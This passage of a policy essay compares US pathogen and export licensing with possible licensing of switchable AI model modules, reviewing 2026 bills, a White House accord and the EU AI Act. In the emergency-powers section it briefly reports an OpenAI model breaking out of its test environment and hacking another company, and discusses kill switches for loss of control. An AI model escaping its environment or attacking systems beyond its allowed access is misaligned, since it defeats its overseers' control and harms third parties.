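The United States licenses access to dangerous pathogens, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, through the Federal Select Agent Program, which the departments of health and agriculture run. Export licensing is the other obvious model, and the Commerce Department has already applied it to AI. Comparing these two licensing systems with a switchable module shows which rules carry over easily.

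The pathogen rules start from a list of named organisms and toxins, which officials review at least every two years. A module label such as "virology" is much vaguer than a list entry such as "Ebola virus". A module's contents depend on which papers a classifier labelled, so two developers could put different knowledge under the same name. A licence would do better to define a hazardous module by what the model can do only with the module on. Officials would have to repeat the test for every new model, because a stronger core might have the same capabilities with the module off.

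FRONTIER defines the hazard by its consequences instead. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must do so in one of several ways, such as giving help that "is not publicly available" with a biological or cyber weapon. The bill also excludes information available elsewhere in substantially similar form. A developer could argue that GRAM's virology module falls outside the definition because it learned from public papers. A regulator could reply that picking out the right facts and explaining them is help that the papers don't give. The outcome of that dispute would probably decide whether the law covered such modules.

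A pathogen laboratory has to register, appoint a responsible official and have the FBI check everyone who will handle the material. Module licences could likewise combine institutional and personal approval, so that a company's good reputation would not be enough to clear all its employees. The pathogen rules are also more precise about foreigners than the June order, which covered them all. They bar nationals of countries that the United States has designated as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Requiring a registered laboratory is reasonable for material that can escape into the air, but it makes less sense for software. A university or national laboratory could instead sponsor an independent researcher and supervise the account.

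Record-keeping carries over less well from laboratories to modules. A vial missing from a laboratory's inventory suggests a theft, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory of modules would not reveal that one had been stolen. It is more useful to record each release of a key, each change to the approved list and, where privacy rules allow, each request that used the module.

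Inspectors can visit a pathogen laboratory without warning. Unannounced checks would be even more important for a module, since an employee could change its setting in a second and change it back before a scheduled audit. FRONTIER would give licensed assessors "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and whatever else they reasonably need, and would require them to report at least every six months. That should give them the training logs and account settings that outside reviewers now lack. The bill lets a developer impose security rules on the assessors, but the assessors must describe any serious limit on their access in the report.

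Fine-tuning should require separate permission. Under the pathogen rules, a laboratory that is allowed to keep an organism still needs separate approval for certain experiments, such as making it resistant to the drugs used against it. Similarly, a licence to question a model with its virology module on should not include the right to train it, because training could strengthen the skill or copy it into the core.

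The pathogen rules also offer a model for open releases. Officials can exempt a weakened strain that no longer poses a severe threat, and laboratories may then use it freely, but the rules apply again if someone restores its virulence. A regulator could similarly exempt a core with its modules deleted if experts tried and failed to restore the skill. Enforcement would be harder for models, however. Few people can restore a virus's virulence, and they need a laboratory that inspectors can find, whereas anyone with the weights and a rented chip can fine-tune in private. The test before release therefore has to be much stricter than it is for a virus.

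A laboratory that loses its registration has to destroy or transfer its samples. Revoking a hosted module is easier, because the licensing body can let the key expire. Revocation does little if the customer has its own unencrypted copy, since nobody can show that the customer deleted every copy. Export licences have the same weakness, because they name the end user and the purpose but depend on later checks in another country. The difficulty of verifying deletion is a strong reason to license only hosted use, or at least to require enclaves that must repeatedly request the key.

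The pathogen rules let a laboratory appeal in writing to the department that made the decision, which is better than Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which did not guarantee an appeal. An outside judge would be better still, because the department may have a stake in the outcome. A module licence would also need an appeal for users, because a court case between a developer and the government does not help a biologist whom the developer has rejected.

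### Three bills for a federal regulator

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls that OpenAI once called for licensing powerful models, before political opinion turned against regulation and policymakers settled on having companies publish safety plans. By late 2026, licensing was before Congress again. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

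Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only full licensing regime, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. That would write into law what the Trump administration already does informally. FRONTIER is less demanding and would require safety plans and assessments but set no binding federal safety standard. The SAFE AI Act, from Jacobs and two colleagues, is the only bill with formal support from both parties, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use, let the commerce secretary block a release, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others.

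Most of SAFE AI would take effect only after 18 months, although its emergency powers would start almost immediately. At the current pace, a developer could release several generations of model in those 18 months. FRONTIER sets shorter limits on each emergency order. According to PolicyRisk, a provisional order in the July version could lapse after about 45 days, and a final order would generally last up to 90 days, with renewals. Such a limit would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and its customers did not know how long the controls would last.

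FRONTIER puts the heaviest duties on the largest companies. A developer would need a licensed assessor only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A second group, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, would have to publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. In a release from the office of Rep. Obernolte, one of the July sponsors, supporters argue that these thresholds let smaller innovators build new technology instead of dealing with red tape.

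The argument is sound for pretraining a leading model, which small companies can't afford, but weaker for add-ons. A small firm could very cheaply train a hazardous adapter for a powerful open model, and it would be exempt from both the safety plan and the audit. The firm might still have to publish a report on what it had built, because FRONTIER counts the computing power used for the original model as well as the later training.

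### Emergency powers and export control

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a narrower law in July, after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. In emergencies such as a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model "or otherwise limit" it. Fines would reach $2 million a day for having no kill switch and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

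Anthropic's draft bill would restrict the government most. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, could take payment from the companies they assessed, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The government would also have to prove its case to a court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

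*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the draft would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. That is fair, but part of the reason is that stopping a release is very easy now, as Lutnick's letter demonstrated. Requiring evidence and a judge is an improvement. The larger problem is that the threat must be "imminent". A virology module becomes dangerous when the wrong person gets access to it, and nobody may know who that is until the attack. A government that had to wait for an imminent threat could rarely keep a module off as a precaution.

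The Remote Access Security Act, the House's January bill to extend export controls to remote access, would affect a model only if the model itself were a controlled item. Rozenshtein notes that the Biden administration briefly put model weights on the control list, but President Trump rescinded the rule. Commerce would still need to control the weights, through a new rule or a letter to one company. It could control only a module, identified by its hash, and leave the core uncontrolled. But the Act would make broad orders easier to defend and give foreign customers no new right of appeal.

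Senators have tried to agree on their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give developers a duty to prevent catastrophic risks and let them challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

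### The White House accord and the EU

On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The auditors could check whether a company follows its own rules for restricted models. But each company chooses its auditor, and the accord gives customers who are denied access no way to appeal.

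The EU's AI Act, which is already law, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of FRONTIER's threshold. Its developer has to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The developer doesn't need a licence before release, but the European Commission can impose fines and require it to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. European users therefore have a regulator of their own, although it can't make an American company offer them a module.

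| Proposal or rule | Who tests the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER | Independent organisations with a federal licence | The commerce secretary |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary |
| Lieu–Moran bill | No testing scheme reported | Homeland Security, in an emergency |
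| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay | The government, if it convinces a court |
| Remote Access Security Act | No testing scheme reported | Commerce, for foreign users of controlled technology |
| White House accord | Auditors whom the company hires | No one has a formal power |
| EU AI Act | The developer, with evaluations by the Commission where needed | The European Commission |

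### Does any of them recognise a part of a model?

None of these schemes is known to have a separate category for a part of a model that the provider can switch on and off. FRONTIER comes closest. Its 22 definitions include a model weight (a single trained number in a frontier model) but not a group of weights with its own purpose. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model "in whole or in part" without registering, so a company could not avoid registration by running only the core. But the module would have no separate rules.

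Some of FRONTIER's rules would still apply to modules. Stealing a module would be a critical safety incident, because the bill covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it. A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new risk assessment. The bill's examples are releasing weights, adding a feature and allowing a new kind of fine-tuning. Turning on a virology module for a new group of customers would probably qualify, and so might loosening a filter for them. The regulator could settle the question in its detailed criteria, which it would have 180 days to write.

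But the public might not hear about the change. FRONTIER lets a developer delay its public report on a confidential deployment for security reasons, as long as the regulator gets a copy. A company could therefore turn on a cybersecurity module for a military customer and tell only the regulator. Some secrecy is reasonable, since naming a power company's testers would help attackers choose their targets. The bill could still require the company to publish how many customers have each module and how many of those customers are government agencies.

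FRONTIER's central test also fits modules poorly. Assessors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, but with a switchable module the answer depends on who is using it. A virology module may be clearly worthwhile in a vaccine laboratory but clearly not in a public chatbot. An assessor who must give a single verdict on the whole model would either keep the module from the laboratory or accept its risk to the public. The bill should let assessors judge each capability profile separately. The same change would help them assess models with filters, because Fable and Mythos are also one model with different risks for different users.

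The EU distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which is a model plus the software around it. This distinction is useful for regulating filters, because a regulator can ask whether the system is safe even though the model inside it has the dangerous capability. A module is part of the model, so the regulator would have to decide whether turning it on creates a new model, a new version or only a new setting. That decision affects who has to retest the model and how soon.

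A definition would help most with emergency orders. Homeland Security's proposed power to "otherwise limit" a model and the Commission's power to require a developer to reduce a risk both seem broad enough to cover turning off one module, but neither requires officials to choose that smaller measure. A law could require them to restrict only the part that creates the danger, unless they had evidence that the rest of the model was dangerous too. For today's filtered models, an equivalent order would close the vetted accounts or tighten one classifier. These narrower orders would also need a time limit and court review, because officials may use them more often than a power that shuts down a product with millions of users.
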